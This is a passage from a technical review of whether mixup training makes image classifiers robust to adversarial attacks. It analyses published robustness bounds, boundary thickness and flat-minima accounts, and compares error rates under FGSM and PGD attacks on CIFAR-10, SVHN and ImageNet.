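$$\varepsilon_i\sqrt{d} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}\cdot\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|}.$$

A training image therefore needs a linearised distance of at least 1.5 to cover the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, where the fraction is one third. At α = 0.2, where the fraction is one seventh, it needs at least 3.5. Perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can reach an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so covering them takes a distance of at least 5.2 at α = 1, or 12.2 at α = 0.2.

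In a linear model, an attack that stops less than halfway to the boundary cannot change the label. Every linear model that fits the training set therefore has 100% robust accuracy on that set at the theorem's radii, with or without mixup. The bound limits the loss, which also depends on how confident the model remains. At α = 1, the worst attack within the radius removes a third of the score. For example, it reduces a score of 3 to 2, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 95% to 88%.

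A neural network's slope can change within the radius, so the linearised distance may be far too optimistic. Suppose an image has a score of 5 and the local slope is 1. The linearised distance is 5, and at α = 1 the radius can be as large as 1.67. If the slope rises to 100 after a distance of 0.1, the score reaches zero at a distance of about 0.15. A real guarantee has to use the steepest slope anywhere, known as the Lipschitz constant L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) recounts that a classifier is provably robust at a point up to an ℓ2 radius of its margin there divided by L. In this example L is 100, so the radius is 5/100 = 0.05. The mixup theorem uses the slope at the training point, which is never larger than L and may be much smaller.

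### Models trained without mixup

The inequality holds for any weights that classify the training set correctly, whether or not they came from mixup training. Mixup contributes only by lowering the left-hand side. Concluding that mixup makes a model more robust than ordinary training does would also require knowing that the ordinary model's adversarial loss is higher, and the theorem gives no lower bound on that loss.

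*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that for a large class of linear models and linearly separable datasets, mixup learns the same classifier as standard training, so the two are equally robust. It also constructs a simple dataset on which minimising the mixup loss gives a classifier that does not minimise the ordinary training loss. The theorem requires the model to fit the original examples, which even a perfect mixup solution may not do, although the paper gives sufficient conditions under which it does.

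### A two-point example

Two training points, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label 0, are enough to show the gap between the exact and approximate losses. Let the score be f(x) = cx with slope c > 0, and let α = 1. The boundary is at zero, so both points are at distance 1 from it for any c. The theorem's radius is one third.

Half of the pairs combine a point with itself, which changes nothing. The other half blend the two points. Averaging over all pairs and mixing weights gives the exact mixup loss

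$$L_{\text{mix}}(c)=\frac12\left[\ln(1+e^{-c})+\frac{c}{12}+\frac1c\int_0^c\ln(1+e^{-t})\,dt\right].$$

Lemma 3.1 gives the approximate version,

$$\tilde L_{\text{mix}}(c)=\ln(1+e^{-c})+\frac{c(1-p)}{3}+\frac{c^2p(1-p)}{6},$$

where p = 1/(1 + e^(−c)) is the probability of the correct class at each training point.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.995% |
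| Mixup loss, exact | 0.440 | 0.278 | 0.458 |
| Mixup loss, approximate | 0.436 | 0.164 | 0.00095 |
| Adversarial loss at radius 1/3, exact | 0.414 | 0.127 | 0.00127 |
| Adversarial loss at radius 1/3, approximate | 0.414 | 0.119 | 0.00045 |

The approximation is good at c = 1, but it misses about 40% of the mixup loss at c = 3 and nearly all of it at c = 10, because it uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at the two training points. When the model is very confident, the loss is almost flat at those points, so the approximation is almost flat everywhere. Mixup also evaluates the model between those points. For example, a blend of 60% of the point at 1 and 40% of the point at −1 lies at x = 0.2. With c = 10, the model gives class 1 a probability of 88% there, although the blended label gives it 60%.

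At c = 10, the approximate mixup loss (0.00095) is larger than the approximate adversarial loss (0.00045), so the theorem's inequality still holds. But the approximate mixup loss is smaller than the exact adversarial loss, so it no longer bounds the loss an attacker can cause. The approximate and exact mixup losses stayed close in the numerical checks on two-moons, but those checks do not show that they would stay close for a network that is nearly certain of its training labels.

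The exact and approximate mixup losses also behave differently as the slope c grows. The exact loss reaches its minimum of 0.274 at a slope of about 3.55, while the approximate loss, like the ordinary training loss, keeps falling towards zero. At c = 10, which ordinary training will eventually pass, the approximate mixup loss is about 0.001, compared with 0.118 at c = 3.55. The exact adversarial loss at radius one third is also lower, at 0.0013 compared with 0.090. By the theorem's measures, the more confident model is better protected, although both models have the same decision boundary and make the same decisions under every attack.

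### An exact bound for linear models

For linear models, one can avoid the approximation altogether. Start from the exact form of the mixup loss, in which each example keeps its own label and its input moves towards a random training input r. The score of the moved input is

$$\theta^{\top}\big(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)r\big)=\lambda\,\theta^{\top}x_i+(1-\lambda)\,\theta^{\top}r.$$

If the inputs are centred, the term containing r averages to zero, so the average score is the original score multiplied by E[λ] = (α + 1)/(2α + 1). The logistic loss is a convex function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average score.

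An attacker who moves x_i a fraction α/(2α + 1) of the way to the boundary shrinks the score by exactly the same factor. For a linear model that classifies the training set correctly, it follows that

$$L_{\text{mix}}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho_i}\ell\big(\theta^{\top}(x_i+\delta),y_i\big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}\cdot\frac{|\theta^{\top}x_i|}{\|\theta\|}.$$

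This version compares the actual mixup and adversarial losses. It holds at any level of confidence, needs no minimum input length and gives each example the full fraction of its distance. In the two-point example at c = 10, it gives 0.458 ≥ 0.00127, which is true but loose.

The same argument does not work for a neural network, because the argument requires the score to change at a constant rate all the way from x_i to r. A ReLU network has a constant slope only until some unit switches on or off, and there may be many such switches along the line between two unrelated photographs.

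### A loss that cannot reach zero

The left-hand side of the exact bound also has a minimum. For α = 1 and C equally common classes, *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* proves that the mixup loss is at least (C − 1)/(2C). With natural logarithms, that is 0.25 for two classes and 0.45 for ten. The minimum comes from the mixed labels. A share (C − 1)/C of the pairs have different classes, and the loss on those pairs averages at least 0.5 when every λ is equally likely.

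With two classes, a model that misclassifies an example gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. An average adversarial loss of 0.25 therefore allows errors on up to 0.25/0.693 = 36% of the training examples. Even if the exact bound held for a neural network and training reached the lowest possible mixup loss, the bound would guarantee only 64% robust accuracy on the training set. At α = 0.2, the lowest possible loss falls to 0.114 and the maximum error rate to 16%, but the radius shrinks from a third of the distance to a seventh.

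The theorem as published concerns the approximate loss, which has no such floor. But training minimises the exact loss, and the two-point example shows that we can infer little about a confident network from a low approximate loss.

The model that reaches the floor in that example is not one the theorem covers. Its probability for class 1 rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so its score is

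$$f(x)=\ln\frac{1+x}{1-x}.$$

The slope of this score grows without limit near the training points, and the linearised distance there shrinks to zero even though the boundary is still at distance 1. A ReLU network without biases cannot represent this function because its score must change linearly along any ray from the origin. For such networks, the lowest possible mixup loss in the example is 0.274 rather than 0.25. Most practical image networks have biases or something equivalent, so they can get closer to 0.25, but only by violating the theorem's assumptions.

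### The constant lower bound on the radius

For logistic regression, Theorem 3.2 replaces the smallest cosine in the training set with a constant that does not depend on the number of training examples. Let q be the share of inputs whose cosine with every relevant weight vector has an absolute value of at least τ. The constant is

$$\tilde R=\tau\,\min\left\{\frac{q\kappa_1}{2\kappa_2-q(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)},\;\sqrt{\frac{4\kappa q}{2-q+4\kappa q}}\right\},$$

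where κ₁ and κ₂ are lower and upper limits on the model's error |p − y|, and κ is a lower limit on p(1 − p).

A constant radius can still be very small. Suppose 90% of inputs have a cosine of at least 0.1, and the model gives the correct class a probability between 60% and 99% on every example. Then R̃ is about 0.002, and at α = 1 the guaranteed radius is about 0.07% of the minimum input length. If the highest probability is 99.9% instead of 99%, the radius is about ten times smaller.

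The theorem also refers to weight vectors that minimise the approximate mixup loss, but these may not exist. If some weight vector classifies every training point correctly, with none exactly on the boundary, scaling it up indefinitely drives the ordinary loss, R1 and R2 all towards zero. A misclassified example can make R1 negative, but its ordinary loss always outweighs this. The total therefore stays above zero, and no finite weight vector attains the minimum, as in the two-point example. The proof assumes that the relevant weight vectors lie in a bounded set. Limiting the size of the weights does restore a minimum, but the constants κ, κ₁ and κ₂ then depend on how strict the limit is.

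### More than two classes

Theorems 3.1 to 3.3 cover only two classes, but part of the argument extends to more. *MixupE* derives the first-order term for any number of classes. With centred inputs and no biases, this term is proportional to the correct class's score minus the probability-weighted average of all the scores, using the model's probabilities. If the model classifies the example correctly, the correct class has the largest score, so the difference cannot be negative. The negative coefficients that *MixupE* found early in training belong to separate parts of this sum, so they do not contradict the theorem once the model fits its training data.

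The second-order term is a bigger problem. With two classes there is one score, so to a first approximation the loss can change in only one direction. With ten classes there are nine score differences, each with its own direction. An attacker can pick the worst of these, while mixup averages over the directions toward other training images.

A model with three classes shows what can go wrong. For an input (u, v), let the correct class have a score of 0 and its two rivals scores of −u − 10v and −u + 10v. At the point (1, 0) both rivals score −1, so the model is right. Their contributions to the gradient of the loss cancel along v, so the gradient points only along u. In that direction the boundary is at distance 1, which suggests a protected radius of one third at α = 1. But lowering v by 0.1 raises the first rival to a tie with the correct class. A one-step attack along the gradient would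 miss this closer boundary, and so would a first-order bound.

### Training points and test points

Every version of the bound averages over the training examples, but robust accuracy is measured on test images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove a separate result about new data for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. They bound the gap between training loss and expected loss by a quantity proportional to √(rank/n), where n is the number of training examples. The rank is the number of dimensions the inputs actually occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. This result covers only the ordinary loss, and the paper gives no equivalent for the loss under attack.

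The gap between training and test performance can be large even for methods that train on attacks directly. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can first rise and then fall during training, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* finds a similar pattern in ordinary accuracy under mixup. In its experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without other data augmentation, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, while the lowest mixup loss reached so far continued to improve. Test accuracy showed no such decline under standard training.

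They attribute this to wrong labels that mixup creates. A blend of two images may resemble a third class, or resemble one of the two classes more strongly than its mixing weight suggests. They prove that such errors occur with some probability unless the true class probabilities change linearly between images. They also show, in a regression model, how training fits the correct pattern first and the errors later. Lowering the left-hand side of the robustness bound can therefore make a network perform worse on new images, at least when no attacker has altered them.

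### Small attacks and one-step attacks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step. But a single-step attack such as FGSM can have a large radius, and a multi-step attack such as PGD can have a tiny one. The adversarial loss is a maximum over all changes within the radius, so a bound on its exact value would cover single-step and multi-step attacks within that radius equally.

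The number of attack steps matters because the bound relies on an approximation. In Lemma 3.2, the worst perturbation is a single step along the gradient of the loss, like FGSM but with the ℓ2 norm. If a model's slope were constant within the radius, no attack within that radius, including PGD, could do better than this step against a two-class model. Experiments find that mixup networks are much weaker against PGD than against FGSM. A one-step attack can therefore look as weak as the theorem predicts even when the network is far from linear within the radius.

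### Later theory and the penalty on gradients

Park and colleagues extended the theorem to CutMix and other mixing methods, but most of its limitations remain. Their short statement of the result compares the approximate mixing loss with "the adversarial loss", while the full version in their appendix approximates both losses. The full version covers only two classes and ReLU networks, contains the same cosine, and states an upper limit on the length of the inputs where the proof needs a lower one. Under FGSM, their ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet had 8.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 27.8% with mixup and 33.6% with CutMix. The theorem gives both mixing methods the same radius formula at equal α, but the tests used α = 0.8 for mixup and α = 1 for CutMix, so the fraction α/(2α + 1) was about 0.31 and 0.33 respectively. CutMix had both the slightly larger fraction and the higher accuracy,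 but the radius also depends on each network's cosines.

The paper also contains a result about errors instead of losses, building on *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*. If classes do not overlap and a model minimises the expected mixing loss, then under certain conditions the model correctly labels new points up to half the distance from their class to the nearest other class. This is closer to what robustness means in practice, but it holds only for points that mixing can produce. Each point must also be closest to the same class in every possible mixture that yields it, and no mixture of other classes may yield it. An attacker can choose points that do not meet these conditions.

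*MixupE* goes beyond the second-order approximation and shows that, if the network is smooth enough, mixup acts on the slope, the curvature and all higher derivatives along the lines between training examples. It nevertheless expects the first-order term to dominate, and strengthens it by adding its absolute value to the loss, which improved accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8% over mixup. The first-order term does not dominate in the two-point example at c = 3, where it contributes 0.047, the second-order term contributes 0.068, and the exact loss is another 0.114 higher. Adding more terms would not always help, because the series no longer converges for the longest moves once c exceeds about 1.8.

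*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) combines mixup with an objective that explicitly guards against unfavourable changes in the data distribution. It proves that the resulting network's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of training examples, s measures the smoothness of the function to be learned and d is the number of input values. An earlier analysis of a related method without mixup had a slower rate of n^(−s/(3s+2d)). For s = 2 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, going from one training image to 50,000 reduces n^(−s/(2s+d)) by less than 1%. The proof also assumes that the mixed examples are independent, which they are not if one forms all possible pairs.

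The best argument for the original theorem is that it identifies a real penalty. R2 grows with the square of the score's slope towards other training examples, and for a model that fits its data R1 also adds to the loss. Minimising the exact mixup loss does restrain the slope in the two-point example, where ordinary training would let it grow forever. This is not true of every model and loss. Mixup leaves the least-squares solution of a linear model unchanged, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* derives an exact identity that explains why:

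$$R_{\text{mix}}=(1-2c_\alpha)R_{\text{ERM}}+2c_\alpha(\bar y-w^{\top}\bar x)^2,\qquad c_\alpha=\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)].$$

At α = 1, the mixup loss is two thirds of the ordinary loss plus one third of the square of the average error. The least-squares solution minimises both terms.

Mixup can increase the gradient of the loss at the same points where it reduces the gradient of the score. In the two-point example, the loss gradient at a training point has size c(1 − p). This is about 0.10 at the slope learned with mixup but only 0.0005 at c = 10, because the loss is almost flat when the model is very confident.

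## Measurements of gradients, boundary thickness and flatness

The theory does not establish how mixup affects real image networks, so researchers have measured trained ones. Some measured how predictions change between images, and others measured how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

### Behaviour between training images

When Zhang and colleagues proposed mixup, they trained two identical networks on CIFAR-10, one with mixup and one without. They evaluated both at the same blends of randomly chosen training images and counted a "miss" whenever the predicted class was neither of the two in the blend, such as "frog" for a blend of a cat and a dog. The mixup network had fewer misses, and its input gradients at the blends were smaller.

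Mixup trains on such blends, so fewer misses on them mostly confirm that training worked. The gradient result is more informative, because the size of the full gradient limits the slope at that point in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. But most blends lie far from any photograph an attacker would start from, and a small gradient at one point does not rule out a steep slope nearby.

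### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measured how gradually predictions change along the direction of an attack. Let g(x) be the probability the network gives class i minus the probability it gives class j. The decision boundary between the two classes is where g = 0. On a line segment from a point x_r that the network assigns to class i to a point x_s that it assigns to class j, boundary thickness is the average length of the part where g lies between two chosen levels a and b:

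$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{a<g(x(t))<b\}\,dt\right],\qquad x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Yang, Khanna and colleagues usually set a = 0 and b = 0.75. With two classes, thickness is then the distance over which the larger class probability falls from 87.5% to 50%. They took x_r from the training set and used PGD to turn it into an adversarial example x_s, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

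The margin of an example is its distance to the boundary, and the margin of a dataset is the smallest such distance. Thickness reduces to the dataset margin if a = 0, b = 1, x_s is the nearest boundary point, and the minimum replaces the average. Unlike the margin, which depends only on where the boundary lies, thickness depends on how gradually the probabilities change around it.

Boundary thickness is sensitive to a model's confidence. For a two-class linear model with weights w, the formula in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* gives a thickness of about 1.95/‖w‖ at the usual levels. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner, although every decision stays the same, with or without an attack.

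Yang, Khanna and colleagues defend boundary thickness by showing that, unlike the margin, it separated the more robust of their adversarially trained networks from the less robust. The smallest margin was almost zero in every network, because some images always lie extremely close to the boundary, and the average margin over images did not separate the networks either.

### Why mixup should thicken the boundary

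Yang, Khanna and colleagues also prove a link to mixup for two classes. Along the line segment between two images of opposite classes, g can range from −1 to 1. If we divide that range into four equal bands, at least one band covers a quarter of the segment or less, because the four parts cannot add up to more than the whole. If g changes at a constant rate, every band covers exactly a quarter, and no other function can make the thinnest band thicker. For a classifier that reproduces every mixed label exactly, g changes at a constant rate, so its boundary is as thick as possible in this sense.

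The proof assumes an exact fit to all mixed labels, which may be impossible. Yang, Khanna and colleagues say it is unclear whether an approximate fit has the same property. The thickest solution is also not unique, because a prediction that swings between the classes several times can be just as thick by this measure, although it is easier to attack.

The proof also concerns only the lines between training images. Suppose the training set consists of the input (5, 0) with label 1 and the input (−5, 0) with label 0, and the model gives class 1 the probability

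$$p(u,v)=0.5+\frac{u}{10}+2v,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. On the line between the two inputs v is zero, so the model reproduces every mixed label and reaches the lowest possible mixup loss. The thickness along that line is 3.75. But an attacker who starts at (5, 0) only has to lower v by slightly more than 0.25 to change the predicted class, and in that direction the thickness is 0.19.

The boundary in this example runs almost parallel to the line between the classes, which researchers call boundary tilting. Tilting also seems to occur in real networks. For every network they measured, Yang, Khanna and colleagues found much larger thickness between random pairs of CIFAR-10 images than along attack directions, and they attribute the difference to tilting.

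To show how such a boundary can arise, they also built an artificial dataset of 81 small squares of points, arranged in a chessboard pattern and padded with noise to 100 dimensions. At first their network learned the chessboard. When they shifted each square up or down by 0.05 along a third axis, much less than the 0.6 between neighbouring squares, the network separated the classes along that axis instead, with a thin boundary that was easy to cross.

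### Thickness and robustness in trained networks

Yang, Khanna and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 in three ways. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by ordinary training with weight decay and then ordinary training without it. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C followed the same order. The mixup networks had weaker weight decay than the ordinary networks that used it, which if anything should have made the mixup networks' boundaries thinner.

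A ranking of three training methods is weak evidence that thickness causes robustness, since the methods differ in other ways too. The evidence on attacks comes from adversarially trained networks, for which Yang, Khanna and colleagues varied the learning rate, two penalties on large weights, the stopping time and the use of cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test. None of these networks used mixup, and each setting may affect robustness in ways unrelated to thickness.

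Yang, Khanna and colleagues also tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to identify the classes. They attacked a network, labelled each adversarial example with the wrong class the attack had aimed for, and trained a new network on these examples. The new network can do well on ordinary test images only if the perturbations contain such patterns. It did worse when the attacked network had a thicker boundary. Mixup was one of the four training methods they compared, so the result suggests that mixup networks rely somewhat less on these fragile patterns.

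### Noisy mixup

Yang, Khanna and colleagues then designed noisy mixup to thicken the boundary further. Before mixing images, it swaps some of them, with probability one half, for random noise labelled as an extra class, "NONE". A blend of 70% cat and 30% noise gets the label 70% cat and 30% NONE. Noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup and raised accuracy under attack.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The transfer attack uses a ResNet-110 as the substitute model, and PGD takes 20 steps under the ℓ∞ norm.

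| Data and network | Method | Clean | Corrupted | Transfer attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| | Mixup-SEP | 95.3 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| | Noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
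| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Mixup | 79.3 | 53.4 | 39.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| | Noisy mixup | 75.5 | 55.5 | 59.7 | 4.3 | 10.3 |

Noisy mixup's largest gains are against transfer attacks. Against PGD at the usual radius of 8/255, a network trained with it still misclassifies 88% of CIFAR-10 images. Noisy mixup also lowers clean accuracy, by 6.1 percentage points for the smaller network on CIFAR-100.

Mixup-SEP is a control that includes the noise images and the NONE class but never blends noise with photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it gains 3.6 points, compared with 5.1 for noisy mixup, so most of noisy mixup's gain there does not require the blending meant to thicken the boundary. Against PGD at 8/255 it gains only 2.4 points, compared with 9.7 for noisy mixup.

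The rest of the gain may not come from thickness either, because blending photographs with noise makes them noisy, and training on noisy photographs is known to improve accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur. Isolating the effect of thickness would require a method that thickens the boundary without training the network on noisy photographs.

### The flat-minima account

Flatness describes how the training loss responds to small changes in a network's weights, rather than its inputs. Such changes barely raise the loss at a flat minimum and raise it a lot at a sharp one. A linear model with one weight shows the connection with robustness. With weight 2 and input 3, the output is 6. Raising either the input to 3.3 or the weight to 2.2 changes the output to 6.6, so a model that tolerates the change in weight should also tolerate the change in input.

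Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend this idea to neural networks trained with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Their argument has three steps:

- To a first-order approximation, every small change to an input has the same effect on the output as some change to the weights, and vice versa.
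- If a network has zero loss on a whole ball of altered copies around each image, its loss is also flat within some radius in weight space.
- Flatness tightens an upper bound on the error under distribution shift. The bound also contains a term for the size of the shift, which augmentation does not reduce.

The guaranteed flat radius can be very small. With the values Yoo and Yoon measured on CIFAR-100, it is about 0.4% (0.20/52.56) of the radius that the augmentation covers around each image. The flatness theorem also compares the sharpest zero-loss solutions with and without augmentation, and training may not find either one.

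Yoo and Yoon did not test mixup, and they say their theory does not cover methods that change labels. The theory would still not cover mixup rewritten with unchanged labels, as in the proof of the robustness bound, because the blended inputs lie on a finite number of lines through each image and cannot fill a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Mixup also cannot reach the zero loss that the theory assumes.

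They tested five other augmentations, and the results only partly fit the theory. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of the images altered by AugMix, which combines several altered versions of an image, were within a distance of 0.5 of the originals, compared with only 0.12% for PixMix, which mixes in other pictures. By the theory, AugMix should do better, but PixMix had the flatter minimum on all three measures. PixMix also had the lower error under an ℓ2 PGD attack, at 90.1%, compared with 92.8% for AugMix and 98.7% for standard training. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the error was at least 99.6% with every augmentation.

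On Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), AugMix, PixMix and RandAugment all gave flatter minima than standard training but higher error under the ℓ2 attack.

### Does mixup find flat minima?

The few measurements of mixup itself do not settle this. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that adding randomly mixed data gave a sharper minimum than standard training. But it computed the loss on original images for the standard network and on both original and mixed images for the mixup network, so the difference in sharpness could come from the data rather than the network. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) included networks trained with and without mixup at α = 0.5 and found that its sharpness measure correlated with ordinary test performance, which is different from robustness.

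Flatness is not a dependable sign of robustness to distribution shift either. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured sharpness in 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, including on shifted test sets. In several experiments, sharper networks consistently made fewer errors under shift. Sharpness mainly reflected training settings such as the learning rate.

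Methods that change flatness directly give better evidence about whether it causes robustness. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, cite earlier findings that this method can improve adversarial robustness without adversarial examples. But a flatter minimum is not always more robust. When Yoo and Yoon added AugMix to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the minimum became flatter by all three measures. The error fell from 69.2% to 62.9% under the ℓ2 attack but rose from 94.6% to 98.4% under the ℓ∞ attack.

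Walter and colleagues argue that flatness protects only a small neighbourhood of each image. They found that attacks often move an image out of a sharp region into a large flat one where the network is confidently wrong. They also derived a formula for the safe radius, but Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in it. The formula omits the gradients of individual examples, which can be nonzero at a minimum of the training loss even though their average is zero. In Opazo's counterexample, with three training points, a small change to the input raises the loss by over 210 times what the formula allows.

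Opazo also shows that adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class can make the sharpness measure behind the formula arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions. Training to reduce the measure can then change the predictions of two such equivalent networks in different ways, so even directly intervening on measured flatness may not isolate a property of the classifier.

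The same measure also depends on confidence. For a single example it is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where w contains the weights of the final layer, φ the features that enter it and p_j the predicted probabilities. The sum approaches zero as the network becomes certain, whether it is right or wrong. Mixup discourages certainty, which tends to raise this measure of sharpness and also tends to increase boundary thickness.

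The earlier example with training points at 1 and −1 shows both effects. If the two classes have opposite weights, the slope mixup learns (3.55) gives a κ of 0.34 and a boundary thickness of 0.55, while a slope of 10 gives a κ of 0.0045 and a thickness of 0.19. By these measures, the mixup model has a boundary almost three times as thick and a minimum about 75 times as sharp, but the two models make the same decision on every input.

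## Mixup-trained classifiers under attack

Networks trained with mixup and no adversarial examples resist one-step attacks much better than ordinary networks do, but iterative attacks still defeat them on almost every image. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and use convolutional networks, mostly on small images.

### The first tests, on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the standard way and one with mixup. For the white-box tests, they attacked one standard network and the mixup network, using each network's own gradients. They used either FGSM or ten steps of iterative FGSM, and each attack could change every pixel by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. For the black-box tests, they made adversarial examples on one standard network and tested the other two networks on them.

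The table shows top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the class the network rates most probable is wrong, and top-5 error, the percentage for which the correct class is not among the five it rates most probable.

| Attack | Standard, top-1 | Mixup, top-1 | Standard, top-5 | Mixup, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7 | 75.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| White-box iterative FGSM | 99.9 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
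| Black-box FGSM | 57.0 | 46.0 | 24.8 | 17.4 |
| Black-box iterative FGSM | 57.3 | 40.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM in terms of top-1 error, but 2.7 is the ratio of the accuracies. Under the attack, the network classifies 24.8% of images correctly with mixup and 9.3% without it. The ratio of the errors is only 1.2. Ratios of small accuracies can also be misleading. By the same calculation, mixup makes the network four times more robust to the iterative attack, although accuracy rises only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, and say that neither network is robust to the white-box iterative attack.

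Top-5 error under that attack is higher with mixup. The correct class stays among the top five predictions for 6.6% of images in the standard network and 4.2% in the mixup network.

The black-box gains are more consistent, at 11 points for FGSM and 16 for the iterative attack. But the attacker's substitute was a standard network with the same architecture as both targets and the same training as the target without mixup. Adversarial examples may transfer less well to the mixup network simply because it differs more from the substitute. An attacker who suspected mixup could train a substitute with it, which this experiment did not test.

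### Adding more steps

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) mainly studies combining mixup with adversarial training, but it also reports attacks on networks trained with mixup alone. It compares FGSM with PGD at two different numbers of steps, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It also includes Manifold Mixup, a variant that blends two images' internal representations at a randomly chosen layer of the network instead of blending their pixels.

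All attacks had an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. PGD started from the original image and took steps of 2/255. The table gives error rates in percent for two architectures, a wide residual network and the smaller PreActResNet18.

| Data and network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | Standard | 4.4 | 56.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| | Mixup | 3.3 | 32.6 | 92.8 | 99.3 |
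| | Manifold Mixup | 3.2 | 38.4 | 89.8 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Standard | 5.9 | 78.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| | Mixup | 4.4 | 38.3 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| | Manifold Mixup | 4.1 | 37.6 | 88.5 | 97.8 |
| SVHN, wide | Standard | 3.1 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| | Mixup | 2.6 | 26.9 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| | Manifold Mixup | 2.5 | 29.7 | 77.5 | 94.8 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Standard | 3.5 | 50.7 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
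| | Mixup | 2.9 | 31.9 | 98.4 | 99.95 |
| | Manifold Mixup | 2.7 | 29.9 | 72.5 | 94.0 |

Mixup lowers the FGSM error by 12 to 40 percentage points. After seven steps of PGD, the largest reduction is 7 points, for the wide network on CIFAR-10, and after 20 steps the reduction is less than one point in every case.

For PreActResNet18 on SVHN, mixup lowers the FGSM error by 19 points but raises the PGD error by 2.1 points with seven steps and 1.3 points with 20. These increases are small, but they suggest that the FGSM result does not reflect a general resistance to perturbations of this size. A network with that resistance should not do worse than a standard one when the attacker searches the same region more carefully.

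A short iterative attack can overstate a network's robustness. On SVHN, PreActResNet18 trained with Manifold Mixup keeps 27.5% accuracy after seven attack steps but only 6.0% after 20. Both attacks search within the same radius, so adversarial examples existed for most of the images still classified correctly after seven steps, but the shorter attack didn't find them.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also used SVHN for the experiment in their theory paper. They trained two wide residual networks, one with mixup and one without, and attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM alone. The mixup network was clearly more accurate. They drew λ from an asymmetric distribution, Beta(5, 0.5). In their analysis, the average fraction an input moves under this distribution is 14%, about the same as at α = 0.2. The experiment fits their claim about small, mostly one-step attacks, but the SVHN results from Lamb and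 colleagues suggest that PGD would have removed most of the advantage.

### How FGSM can rank mixup above adversarial training

In *Manifold Mixup* (2018), Verma, Lamb and colleagues report that a PreActResNet18 trained with mixup on CIFAR-10 had 71.5% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 36.3% for standard training. They also cite 56.1% for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. By this measure, mixup beats a method designed to resist attacks, without needing to generate adversarial examples for training.

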